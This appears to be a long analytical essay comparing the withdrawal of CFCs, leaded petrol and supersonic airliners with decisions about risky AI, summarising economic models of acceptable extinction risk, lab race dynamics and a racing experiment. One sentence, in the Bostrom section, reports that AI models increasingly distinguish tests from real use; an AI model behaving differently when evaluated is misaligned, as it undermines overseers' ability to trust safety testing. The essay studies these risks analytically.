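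The engineers who added lead to petrol to prevent knocking knew that alcohol also worked, but it took far more alcohol than lead, and General Motors could patent the use of lead. Leaded petrol then dominated the market for half a century.

Most new American cars from 1975 had catalytic converters, which remove pollutants other than lead from exhaust. Lead ruins the converters, so the EPA required large petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel from 1974. Unleaded petrol was then available across the country, but leaded was cheaper, and many drivers put it into cars built for unleaded. EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985) lists this practice and tampering with engines as the two main reasons for stricter limits on lead in petrol.

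Evidence of harm to the public was also growing. Between 1976 and 1980, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third as refiners used less of it. Cry Wolf Project's *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline Evidence* attributes the decline to the EPA's rules. The industry disputed the health studies and tried to reverse the limits in 1978, 1982 and 1985, according to the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund (2011).

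In February 1985 EPA economists set out the case for cutting lead by about 90%. Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985), in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, estimated that in 1986 this would cost refiners about $600 million, or a little over half a cent for each gallon of petrol sold in the country. They put the benefits at $7.8 billion:

- $5.9 billion from lower blood pressure in adults, which meant fewer heart attacks and strokes;
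- $0.9 billion from lower car maintenance costs;
- $0.6 billion from medical care and special education that children would no longer need;
- $0.4 billion from less of other pollutants and better fuel economy.

The evidence on blood pressure was new, and when the EPA announced the rule, it was still asking for comments on that evidence. Without that evidence, the benefits would still have been about three times the cost. The rule limited lead to 0.10 grams per gallon. The EPA did not ban lead completely then because it had concluded that some older engines needed 0.04 to 0.07 grams to prevent damage, according to GAO's *Air Pollution* (1986).

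The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, more than seventy years after the first warnings. Companies kept selling the additive in poorer countries. One of them, Innospec, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing Iraqi officials in order to sell it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. Many small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

### Supersonic airliners

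An aircraft flying faster than sound produces a boom audible along its whole route. In 1964 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) exposed Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for six months. The share of residents who said they could live with the booms fell from 91% to 73%, and people filed more than 5,000 damage claims. These figures appear in Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?*, which also describes the physicist William Shurcliff's campaign against the government's planned supersonic airliner. Congress stopped funding the airliner in 1971, and in 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land.

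Supersonic airliners are a weak example of a society giving up a valuable technology to protect the people below, because it is doubtful that they would have made money even without the ban. The American airliner depended on public money, and economists doubted that it would ever pay for itself. The British and French airliner Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. It could still fly at supersonic speed over the Atlantic, where many rich travellers wanted to save time, but only British Airways and Air France ever flew it, and both were state-owned at the time. It carried about 100 people and burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet. Pan Am and TWA dropped their options to buy it in January 1973, about three months before the ban took effect, though they may have expected the ban. The Soviet Union let its own supersonic airliner fly over land, but ended passenger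 service after 55 flights.

The ban shrank the market for supersonic travel, especially by ruling out fast flights between the American coasts. But the aircraft lost money even on routes where they could legally fly at full speed. Without subsidies, their private value was probably negative, so the answer to the test's second question, whether anyone could have profited, is probably no.

The United States may now lift its ban on supersonic flight over land. A June 2025 executive order required the FAA to repeal the ban by 3 December 2025, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. The FAA missed that deadline and published a proposal on 2 July 2026. It took comments until 17 August and had not issued a final rule by mid-September. In March 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill requiring a similar change and sent it to the Senate.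 Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026) reports that the FAA still has to propose noise rules for take-off and landing, and aims to finish both those and the overland rules by mid-2027.

The proposal would replace the speed limit with a limit on the sonic boom. Pressure at the ground could rise by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, about one eighteenth of the rise Concorde produced. Pilots could meet the limit by choosing a height and speed at which the air bends the boom upwards before it reaches the ground. Boom Supersonic demonstrated this with a test aircraft in February 2025. The method works only at speeds slightly above the speed of sound, so passengers would save less time than on Concorde.

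The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) points out that the 1973 ban was meant to protect people from sonic booms, and that officials at the time foresaw that supersonic flight without booms might become possible. If the new limit works, the ban will end but most of the protection will remain. Popular Science objects that nobody has yet tested how communities respond to the new aircraft, and that the economic problems persist.

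### What the substitutes explain

| | CFCs | Leaded petrol | Supersonic airliners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private profit | Low for DuPont by the 1980s | Good for additive makers, small saving for refiners | Probably negative without subsidies |
| Substitute available | Early for sprays, mostly after the treaty for other uses | Alcohol from the 1920s, unleaded petrol across the US from 1974 | Ordinary jets throughout |
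| Visibility of harm | Low until the ozone hole of 1985 | Obvious in factories, hidden among the public | Immediate and loud |
| Years from warning to withdrawal | About 22 in rich countries, 36 worldwide | More than 70 in the US, about 97 worldwide | About 10 from the first US protests to the ban on overland flight |
| Reversed? | No, despite some illegal production | No | Proposed in 2026, with a limit on booms |

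Substitutes made all three withdrawals easier. Companies stopped using CFCs in sprays first because pump bottles were cheap, refiners could replace lead for about half a cent a gallon, and travellers could take a slower plane. Unlike Europe's restrictions on GM crops, the withdrawals of CFCs and leaded petrol eventually became worldwide. This would have been much harder to achieve if people had had to give up refrigerators or cars.

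Most buyers of CFCs and leaded petrol switched to substitutes only after governments limited the harmful products, which were cheaper. Drivers kept buying leaded petrol when unleaded was on sale at the next pump, and DuPont shelved its work on CFC replacements when the threat of regulation faded.

Three cases can't show how often harmful products are given up, especially since two of them are well known because the withdrawal succeeded. Cigarettes kill millions of people a year and are still sold almost everywhere. But the history of CFCs supports Drago's point that policy helps to determine which substitutes exist, since companies did most of their work on replacements after governments had agreed to restrict CFCs.

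## How large a risk of catastrophe a large gain could justify

The makers of leaded petrol profited while most of the harm fell on other people. If a company built an AI system that killed everyone, its owners and engineers would die too, which gives them a selfish reason for caution. How strong that reason is depends on how likely they think the catastrophe is and how much they expect to gain if it doesn't happen.

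### When the builder would die too

Grace thinks an AI system that would very probably destroy the world is not worth having, so people who chose not to build it would not be resisting a temptation. She compares this to eating sand, which people all over the world avoid without a treaty because hardly anyone who knows what sand is wants to eat it.

She allows for exceptions besides simple mistakes. Builders may expect to enjoy the benefits before the harm comes, or may care more about a scientific triumph than about part of the future.

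The argument also weakens as the risk gets smaller. American government agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million. At that rate, a 1% chance of dying is equivalent to losing $100,000, and an engineer who expects to earn $5 million from the system would accept it. But the same risk to all 340 million Americans is equivalent to losing $34 trillion, more than their country produces in a year. Builders bear the risk of their own deaths, but this is a tiny part of the harm. Grace's point therefore applies to systems that would probably kill their makers. At a risk of a few per cent, private and social value can differ as much as they did for leaded petrol.

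### Jones's rule

Even a planner who gave full weight to everyone's death might accept some risk for a large enough gain. Jones calculated how much risk in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in a journal in 2024.

In his simplest model, the planner chooses how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption at a rate g and carries a chance δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics simple, he assumes that the whole gain and the whole risk arrive at once, and that survivors consume c every year from then on.

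Let u(c) be the utility, or wellbeing, that a person gets from a year of consuming c, with death counting as zero. The planner wants to maximise

e^(−δT) × u(c).

The size of the population and the discount rate multiply this expression but don't change the best T. Running the AI for a little longer raises utility at the rate g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. It also destroys utility at an expected rate of δ × u(c). The planner should continue while the gain is larger than the loss:

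g × c × u′(c) > δ × u(c), or

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) < g/δ.

The left side of the last line is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The AI is worth running until this value reaches g/δ. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and that a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the value today is about 6. If the AI raises consumption by 10% a year at a yearly risk of 1%, g/δ is 10, and the planner should run it until the value rises from 6 to 10.

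How long this takes depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number called risk aversion. If risk aversion is 1, utility is logarithmic and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If it is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before.

| Risk aversion | Years of use | Final consumption, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
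|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln(c/c₀). It reaches 10 when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10% a year. The risk over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. With risk aversion of 2, the value is 7c/c₀ − 1, which reaches 10 once consumption has risen by only 57%.

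If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner should stop at once in all three cases. With 10% growth, the AI is never worth running if the yearly risk is above about 1.7%.

The simple model leaves out growth that would occur without AI. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) adds ordinary growth of 2% a year, which reduces the best period of AI use from 37 years to 15 in one case and to zero in another. The paper also tests a six-month pause that makes the AI slightly safer. With AI growth of 30% a year, the pause is worthwhile only when risk aversion is low.

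### Why unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk

When risk aversion is above 1, utility has a ceiling. With risk aversion of 2, utility equals 7 − c₀/c, where c is consumption and c₀ is its current level. Utility is therefore 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles, and never more than 7, so even unlimited consumption would make life only one sixth better. A planner who could have unlimited consumption immediately should refuse it if the risk of extinction were above one in seven, or 14%. In a fuller model, Jones also counts the 2% yearly growth that people would have without AI, which halves the acceptable risk to 7%.

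Logarithmic utility is unbounded, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and much of the economic literature assumes risk aversion above 1. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) likewise find that a planner with realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to prevent extinction, and might give up AI that can replace all human labour if the risk could not be reduced to zero. They too find that this conclusion changes only if utility is unbounded.

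Poor people should accept more risk than rich people, because extra consumption improves their lives more. Suppose risk aversion is 2, the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1%, and AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year. Someone who consumes half the American average would want to run the AI for about eleven years, at a total risk of 11%. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 years of consumption, and would not want to run it at all.

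### Longer lives

AI might also cure diseases. In Jones's fuller model, the risk of extinction occurs once, at adoption, and the planner either adopts the AI permanently or never uses it. The table gives the largest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

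Longer lives matter so much because extra years don't lose value as extra consumption does. In the model, 1% of people die each year without AI, and the planner discounts the future by a further 1% a year. A constant yearly benefit of 1 is worth 1/0.02 = 50 today. If AI halves the death rate, the same benefit is worth 1/0.015 = 66.7. For that improvement alone, the planner should accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 1 − 50/66.7 = 25%.

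The case for taking a large risk therefore depends much more on whether AI would lengthen lives than on how rich it would make people. It also depends on whether anything else could lengthen lives. If safer AI designed only for medical research could halve the death rate, the riskier kind's remaining advantage would be faster growth. With risk aversion of 2 or 3, faster growth alone justifies only a few per cent risk of catastrophe.

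### How much to spend on safety

If companies are going to build advanced AI anyway, society can still pay to make it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) compares the problem with the covid pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's economic output to limit a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person.

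But spending may remove only part of the risk. In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in about ten years. Half of that risk is unavoidable, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This counts only people alive today. If society also counts one future generation as large as the present one, the best spending level rises to 29.5% of output.

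Jones then ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of output a year, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. But in a third of them it was zero, because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Spending nothing would also be best if money were only a fifth as effective as in the main example. As with Li Gan's schedule for safety research, the answer depends on how much each dollar reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. In later slides, Jones claims more modestly that $100 billion a year, or a third of 1% of American output, is easy to justify.

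### Bostrom's case for people now alive

Bostrom's argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) relies even more on longer lives. He thinks building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is more like risky surgery for a fatal illness than like Russian roulette, the comparison some writers make. His reason is that about 170,000 people die every day, and without superintelligence everyone now alive will die too.

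He counts only existing people, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a chance x of killing everyone, would lengthen the average remaining life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%.

If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching, but it may be better to wait while researchers make the system safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the rate afterwards, and r the yearly rate at which the risk of catastrophe falls. Bostrom's formula implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

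(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If the risk falls by 10% a year, they should launch once it reaches about 19%. If it falls by only 1% a year, they should launch at 69%, because many of them would die while waiting for a small improvement. The table gives some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with the results for a 3% yearly discount rate in brackets.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% | Starting risk of 80% |
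|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None (none) | None (29 years) | 14 years (76 years) |
| 10% | 8 months (2.6 years) | 9.4 years (11.3 years) | 13.8 years (15.8 years) |
| 50% | 2.6 years (2.6 years) | 3.9 years (3.9 years) | 4.6 years (4.6 years) |

Discounting lengthens many of the waits, since most of the extra life lies centuries ahead.

Bostrom also expects safety to improve fastest just after a working system exists, when researchers can test it. He therefore suggests developing the capability quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. The speed of that improvement is an assumption, and one reason to doubt it is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues.

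Bostrom accepts much larger risks than Jones partly because he assumes lives would become 35 times as long, while Jones assumes they would double. Bostrom also allows for life becoming much better. If superintelligence made life twice as good without lengthening it, his formula would permit a 50% risk, while Jones's model with risk aversion of 2 would permit at most 14%.

Critics in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* object that the main analysis neglects other ways to extend life. Bostrom agrees that better longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. In one of his scenarios, where a working system is available and the starting risk is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, but it would be 6.3 years if medicine had already lowered death rates to the level he expects from superintelligence.

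### Who has agreed to the risk

A single launch date can't suit everyone. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, then under Bostrom's formula the best wait before launch is about four months for someone with ten years left to live, and about thirteen years for someone with sixty. He acknowledges this conflict and notes that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch.

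The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that risking catastrophe for a large gain requires people's consent. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he imagines a taxi driver who asks the family in his car whether to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Saving five minutes is too small a gain for the example to show that a 1% risk is too high when people could gain centuries of life, but the example does illustrate consent, because the driver asks the passengers first.

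Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and asks instead for at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree. The surgery comparison also overlooks consent. A patient normally decides whether to have an operation, but as one LessWrong commenter points out, a planner decides in Bostrom's analysis.

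Häggström doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. This is a guess, but Bostrom's calculation is not evidence against it, because Bostrom estimates how long and how well people would live, not what risks they would accept. Even if most people accepted the risk, those who rejected it would still be exposed to it.

### People not yet born

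Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another million years, and waiting a century would cut the risk from 5% to 1%. The delay would use up 0.01% of that future, while the lower risk would save 4% of it on average. Anyone who gives future people equal weight should therefore wait, even though nearly everyone now alive would die during the wait. Bostrom's earlier work supports very long delays on these grounds, and he says he would not endorse the narrower view, all things considered.

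Commenters on LessWrong reply that existing people also care about their children and humanity's future, so even a calculation limited to existing people should include those wishes. Bostrom answers that people love their parents too, which favours an earlier launch, and that governments spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations. That spending shows that people give the future less weight than the present, but they may still give it some, and even a small weight could matter when the loss includes every later generation.

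In Jones's model, caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of catastrophe. When he lowers the discount rate, the largest acceptable risk for unlimited consumption falls from 7% to 3% with risk aversion of 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, lowering the discount rate raises the largest acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer as well.

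In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley warn that the argument from future generations implies that people today should accept extreme sacrifices to reduce the risk of extinction, so they think democratic governments can't base policy on that argument. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

### Invented risks and a single planner

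Jones calls his yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up", yet with logarithmic utility, society should run the AI for forty years if the risk is 1% and not at all if it is 2%. Surveys don't settle whether the risk is acceptable. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With risk aversion of 2 and 10% growth, the largest acceptable risk is 4.9% if AI doesn't lengthen lives and 29% if it halves the death rate. Both medians are above the first limit and well below the second.

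The models also omit some bad outcomes. Jones assigns death a value of zero, and the risk in Bostrom's model is extinction. A commenter on LessWrong points out that people might instead end up in permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. If such a life were as bad as present life is good, it would be twice as large a loss as death. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people, but acknowledges that many would consider extinction worse.

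Jones and Bostrom both imagine one decision-maker acting for everybody. Their simplest models also leave out the option of adopting AI gradually and learning from its use, and Gans found that this option could justify starting sooner. Bostrom accepts that nobody fully controls the timing and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. He warns that a badly designed pause could move the work to military projects or less careful countries, or become permanent.

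In practice, companies decide how much risk to take, and their leaders may accept more than a planner would. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) concludes that selfish people who value their own survival should take larger gambles than humanity as a whole. They will die within decades anyway, so they lose less from a catastrophe and more from a delay. Jones suggests in his slides that entrepreneurs may also be less risk-averse than other people, which would put them closer to the 33% in his first table than to the 2%.

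Liability can't correct this, since nobody would be left to sue or pay damages after an extinction. Jones instead raises the possibility of taxing AI chips and spending the revenue on safety research.

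## What changes when a rival may build it anyway

A company that thinks an AI system is too dangerous can decline to build it but can't stop its rivals from doing so. If a rival goes ahead, the cautious company still faces the same possible catastrophe and may also lose its customers. To judge whether this adoption pressure should change the company's decision, we need to compare what it loses by declining when a rival builds the system with what it loses by declining when no rival does.

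### Two players and one disaster

Grace makes this comparison with a game in which two players each choose whether to build a powerful AI. Building costs 1. If only one player builds and all goes well, the builder takes 10 from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a probability p of a disaster that costs each player 10 instead. A lone builder therefore expects

−1 + 10(1 − p) − 10p = 9 − 20p.

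| | If the rival builds | If the rival doesn't build |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from building | −1 − 10p | 9 − 20p |
| Payoff from declining | −10 | 0 |

A player who declines to build gives up 9 − 20p if the rival holds back and 9 − 10p if the rival builds. The loss is 10p larger when the rival builds because declining can no longer prevent the disaster.

If p is below 0.45, each player does best by building, regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if neither built. Between 0.45 and 0.9, each does best by matching the other's choice. Above 0.9, neither builds. In Grace's own example, p is 0.5, and each player loses 6 if both build and nothing if neither does.

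In the middle range, but not below 0.45, a promise to hold back is enough without anyone to enforce it, because neither player gains by breaking it. They only need to believe each other. Grace points out that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China could get it to slow down by offering to do the same.

These thresholds depend on invented payoffs, as Grace acknowledges. In the game, losing to a rival is as bad as the disaster. If the disaster cost each player 100 instead of 10, the lower threshold would fall to about 0.08, but the upper one would stay at 0.9 because, in the game, a second builder adds no danger. If each project carried its own risk p, the upper threshold would also fall, to about 0.09. "They will build it anyway" is therefore a much better reason to build when a second project would add little to the danger.

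Grace also tried a richer model in which players divide their effort between speed and safety. In one case, an unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the opponent puts all their effort into speed, and half of any safety work also protects the opponent's AI. Working only on safety is still the player's best choice, even though it gives up a 50% chance of winning, because it takes the opponent halfway to full safety. The best choice changes with the numbers, so Grace concludes only that it isn't obvious whether racing serves a player's own interests.

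Rivals may also be unequal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states, one ahead of the other, and gives each its own risk threshold above which it would pause even if the other kept racing. A single number for the risk at which countries stop can therefore be misleading.

### The most optimistic actor decides

Somebody may build a harmful technology even if nobody is competing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider actors who all want what is best for everyone but judge a project differently. If N actors could each start a harmful project, and each has a probability e of wrongly thinking it worthwhile, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

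1 − (1 − e)^N.

With ten actors and a 10% chance of error each, this is 65%. With three actors it is 27%.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. Other scientists may well have kept quiet too. When war broke out, Rotblat decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told colleagues. His change of mind was enough to set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

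The 65% figure depends on the actors making their mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same misleading evidence, they will tend to be wrong together, and the chance that someone proceeds could be as low as 10%. If their errors are independent and they proceed only with a majority vote, the chance of approving the harmful project would be about 1 in 7,000.

Actors who can't communicate could each demand stronger evidence before acting. To keep the total chance of a mistake at 10%, each of the ten would have to cut its own chance to about 1%. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, argues that people who know they are fallible would take this precaution, so the curse doesn't affect every group. But they would need to know roughly how many others could act, and their caution would also stop some good projects.

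When any one party can instead block a project, too many good projects get stopped. Ten reviewers who each have a veto and a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project would stop 65% of good projects. Bostrom and colleagues also concede that many people who defied their peers turned out to be right, and that Daniel Ellsberg, had he followed their principle, might not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was.

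### When profit-seeking firms slow down

Leaders of several AI companies called in 2026 for a slower pace of development. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether firms that care only about profit would ever slow down without a government making them. In their model, two firms each choose a speed from zero to full and can change it at any time. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good.

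At full speed, a firm raises its own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β. Suppose α is 30% a year, β is 20%, and g is one half. If both firms race, each one's profits grow by 10% a year. If both keep pace with safety, profits grow by 5%. So racing together adds 5 percentage points of growth, and both firms prefer to keep pace if the yearly risk from being ahead of safety is greater than

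(1 − g)(α − β) = 5%.

Now suppose that a leading firm expects its rival to race regardless. By slowing to the pace of safety research, it gives up half of the 30% growth that its own work would bring. It will do this, at least for a while, only if the yearly risk is greater than

(1 − g)α = 15%.

When the risk is below 5%, the firms race. Above 15%, keeping pace with safety is stable and permanent racing is not. Between those levels, either can happen. At a risk of 10% and a discount rate of 12%, keeping pace is worth 14.3 times a firm's current yearly profit, and racing is worth 8.3 times. But a firm that expects its rival to race will race too, the same trap as in the middle range of Grace's game.

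When one firm is ahead, only its position determines the danger, so only that firm can reduce the danger by slowing down. In the cooperative outcome, the leader waits while the follower races to catch up, and then both advance only as fast as safety does. This requires the leader to give up its lead, and a follower moving at full speed isn't necessarily breaking the arrangement.

Firms can also put off stopping until it is too late. If they are level with each other but already ahead of safety, they can stop until safety catches up, though they bear the risk while they wait. With the same figures, they would wait up to about 4.3 years, and would race instead if catching up would take longer.

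Greater danger, more patience and faster safety research all make restraint easier in this model. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed, the two cutoffs would fall to 2% and 6%. But the firms count only their own lost profits, so at a yearly risk of 4% they would keep racing even if the disaster killed millions of people.

### Hidden progress and distrust

AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may not know how far they have got. When Fudenberg and Koh add a lag before each firm sees the other's progress, a firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. With the figures above, the longest lag that still allows the firms to keep pace depends heavily on the danger:

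| Yearly risk when ahead of safety | Longest lag at which firms can keep pace |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None, since they race anyway |
| 6% | 17 months |
| 10% | 7.7 years |
| Above 15% | Any |

Firms may therefore gain by letting an outside evaluator report on their unreleased models. This helps most when the risk is moderate. If the risk is low, firms race even when they have full information.

Greater openness can also backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. In this model, the danger comes from advancing the technology, so it ends when both firms stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point at which a firm would stop if it expected its rival to advance no further. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and have no reason to continue alone. If firms learn too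 slowly that a rival has stopped, both may keep racing until disaster strikes.

Each firm may also suspect that the other will never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium of the model ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. If it is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. At moderate trust, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because each firm then loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Only much faster detection makes it worthwhile to stop first. An inspection scheme that is too slow might therefore lead companies to wait for each other.

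### The parts of the pressure to race

These models show when racing is stable, but not which part of the pressure to race matters most. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Li Gan, 2026) divides that pressure into three parts. In its model, three AI labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Half of the industry's value is a prize that one lab will win, and a lab that arrives early has better odds of winning it.

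For a lab, arriving a month earlier is worth 0.25% because income comes sooner and another 2.5% because it is more likely to win the prize, or 2.75% in total. But one lab's delay removes only a third of the danger that a delay by all three would remove. Each lab therefore accepts another month of delay only if a month's delay by everyone would cut the accumulated risk by at least

3 × 2.75% = 8.25%.

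A common rule for all three labs would need only 0.25%, because delaying them all together doesn't change their odds of winning. Of the 8.25%, 0.25% comes from impatience, 0.5% from each lab ignoring the danger it creates for the other two, and 7.5% from the contest between them.

Gan applies this to the period between AI that automates programming and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The starting figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which labs working at full speed get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

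| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab cuts its share to 0.06% | 35% at each rival | 57% |
| Each lab counts all the harm its research may do to the labs | 3.1% | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule that is best for the labs | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. This doesn't mean the contest causes 91% of the danger, because each force multiplies the effect of the other, and the contest's share therefore depends on which is removed first. If labs first start counting the harm to each other, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average over the two orders is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

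Nobody measured the strength of the contest either. Gan chose it so that racing labs in the model would devote half of their computing power to capability, as they do in the scenario, so the 7.5% is what remains after the other two parts are accounted for. The method also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because no strength of contest then produces that split. AI researchers' median estimates of 5–10% fall below that limit, although they don't assume development at full speed. The direction of the results is therefore more credible than their size.

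In this model, when one lab almost stops, its rivals also slow down somewhat, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points. That is only a little over a quarter of the reduction from the common rule for all labs, but it counts against the argument that a single refusal is pointless.

More safety research has a similarly small effect unless speed is also limited. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the labs would race harder, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. If labs published every advance immediately, they would slow to the pace set by the common rule, because nobody could get ahead. In practice, labs keep some research private and publish with a delay, and their foreign rivals would read the results.

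### An experiment with paired players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. Of the 471 people they recruited online, 340 finished and 338 are in the main analysis. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each company chose between safe development, which moved it one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth onwards. The winner received 100 units, worth £2.

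A winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose everything. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen it, reaching a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, if every round was unsafe. Before the study began, the researchers predicted that people would act more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

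| Maximum risk | Average share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 56.4% |

The researchers added the 10% group later. Its participants behaved less safely than the others by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate difference that was only just statistically significant.

The rules may explain why the 60% and 90% risk levels made so little difference, because a little unsafe development could raise a player's expected earnings even at the highest risk. In a nine-round race at that level, two players who always chose safe development would tie and earn 59 units each. A player who made one unsafe choice against such a rival would win, with only a 10% chance of losing everything, and would expect to earn about 99 units.

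Players mostly responded to each other's choices. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were 2.4 times as high after the opponent had made one, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after their predictions had failed. In the type of analysis they had planned, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

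The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker still. In the simplest analysis that included race position, players who were ahead made slightly more unsafe choices. In the most detailed one, each step ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but only if both players had just chosen safe development. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, those further ahead made slightly more unsafe choices.

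The experiment also didn't include a shared catastrophe, because a setback hurt only the winner who had taken the risk. Every participant had a rival, so the results can't show whether competition made people act less safely than they would have alone. The results are best read as tentative evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking when small sums are at stake.

### More rivals, unequal beliefs

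Most of this work models two players, but there are more than two AI developers, and they disagree about the danger. The results depend on assumptions about what rivals believe, what they can see and what they stand to win, and these assumptions differ between studies.

| Source | Beliefs about the danger | What rivals can see | What they can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | Both players know p | Not the other's choice | 10, the same size as the loss in a disaster |
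| Bostrom and colleagues | Separate estimates with independent errors | Not each other's estimates | Nothing for themselves |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Both firms know the risk | Each other's capability, at once or after a known lag | Profits that grow with any lead |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Both know the risk but may doubt the other's rationality | The other's stop, at once or after a delay | Profits that grow with any lead |
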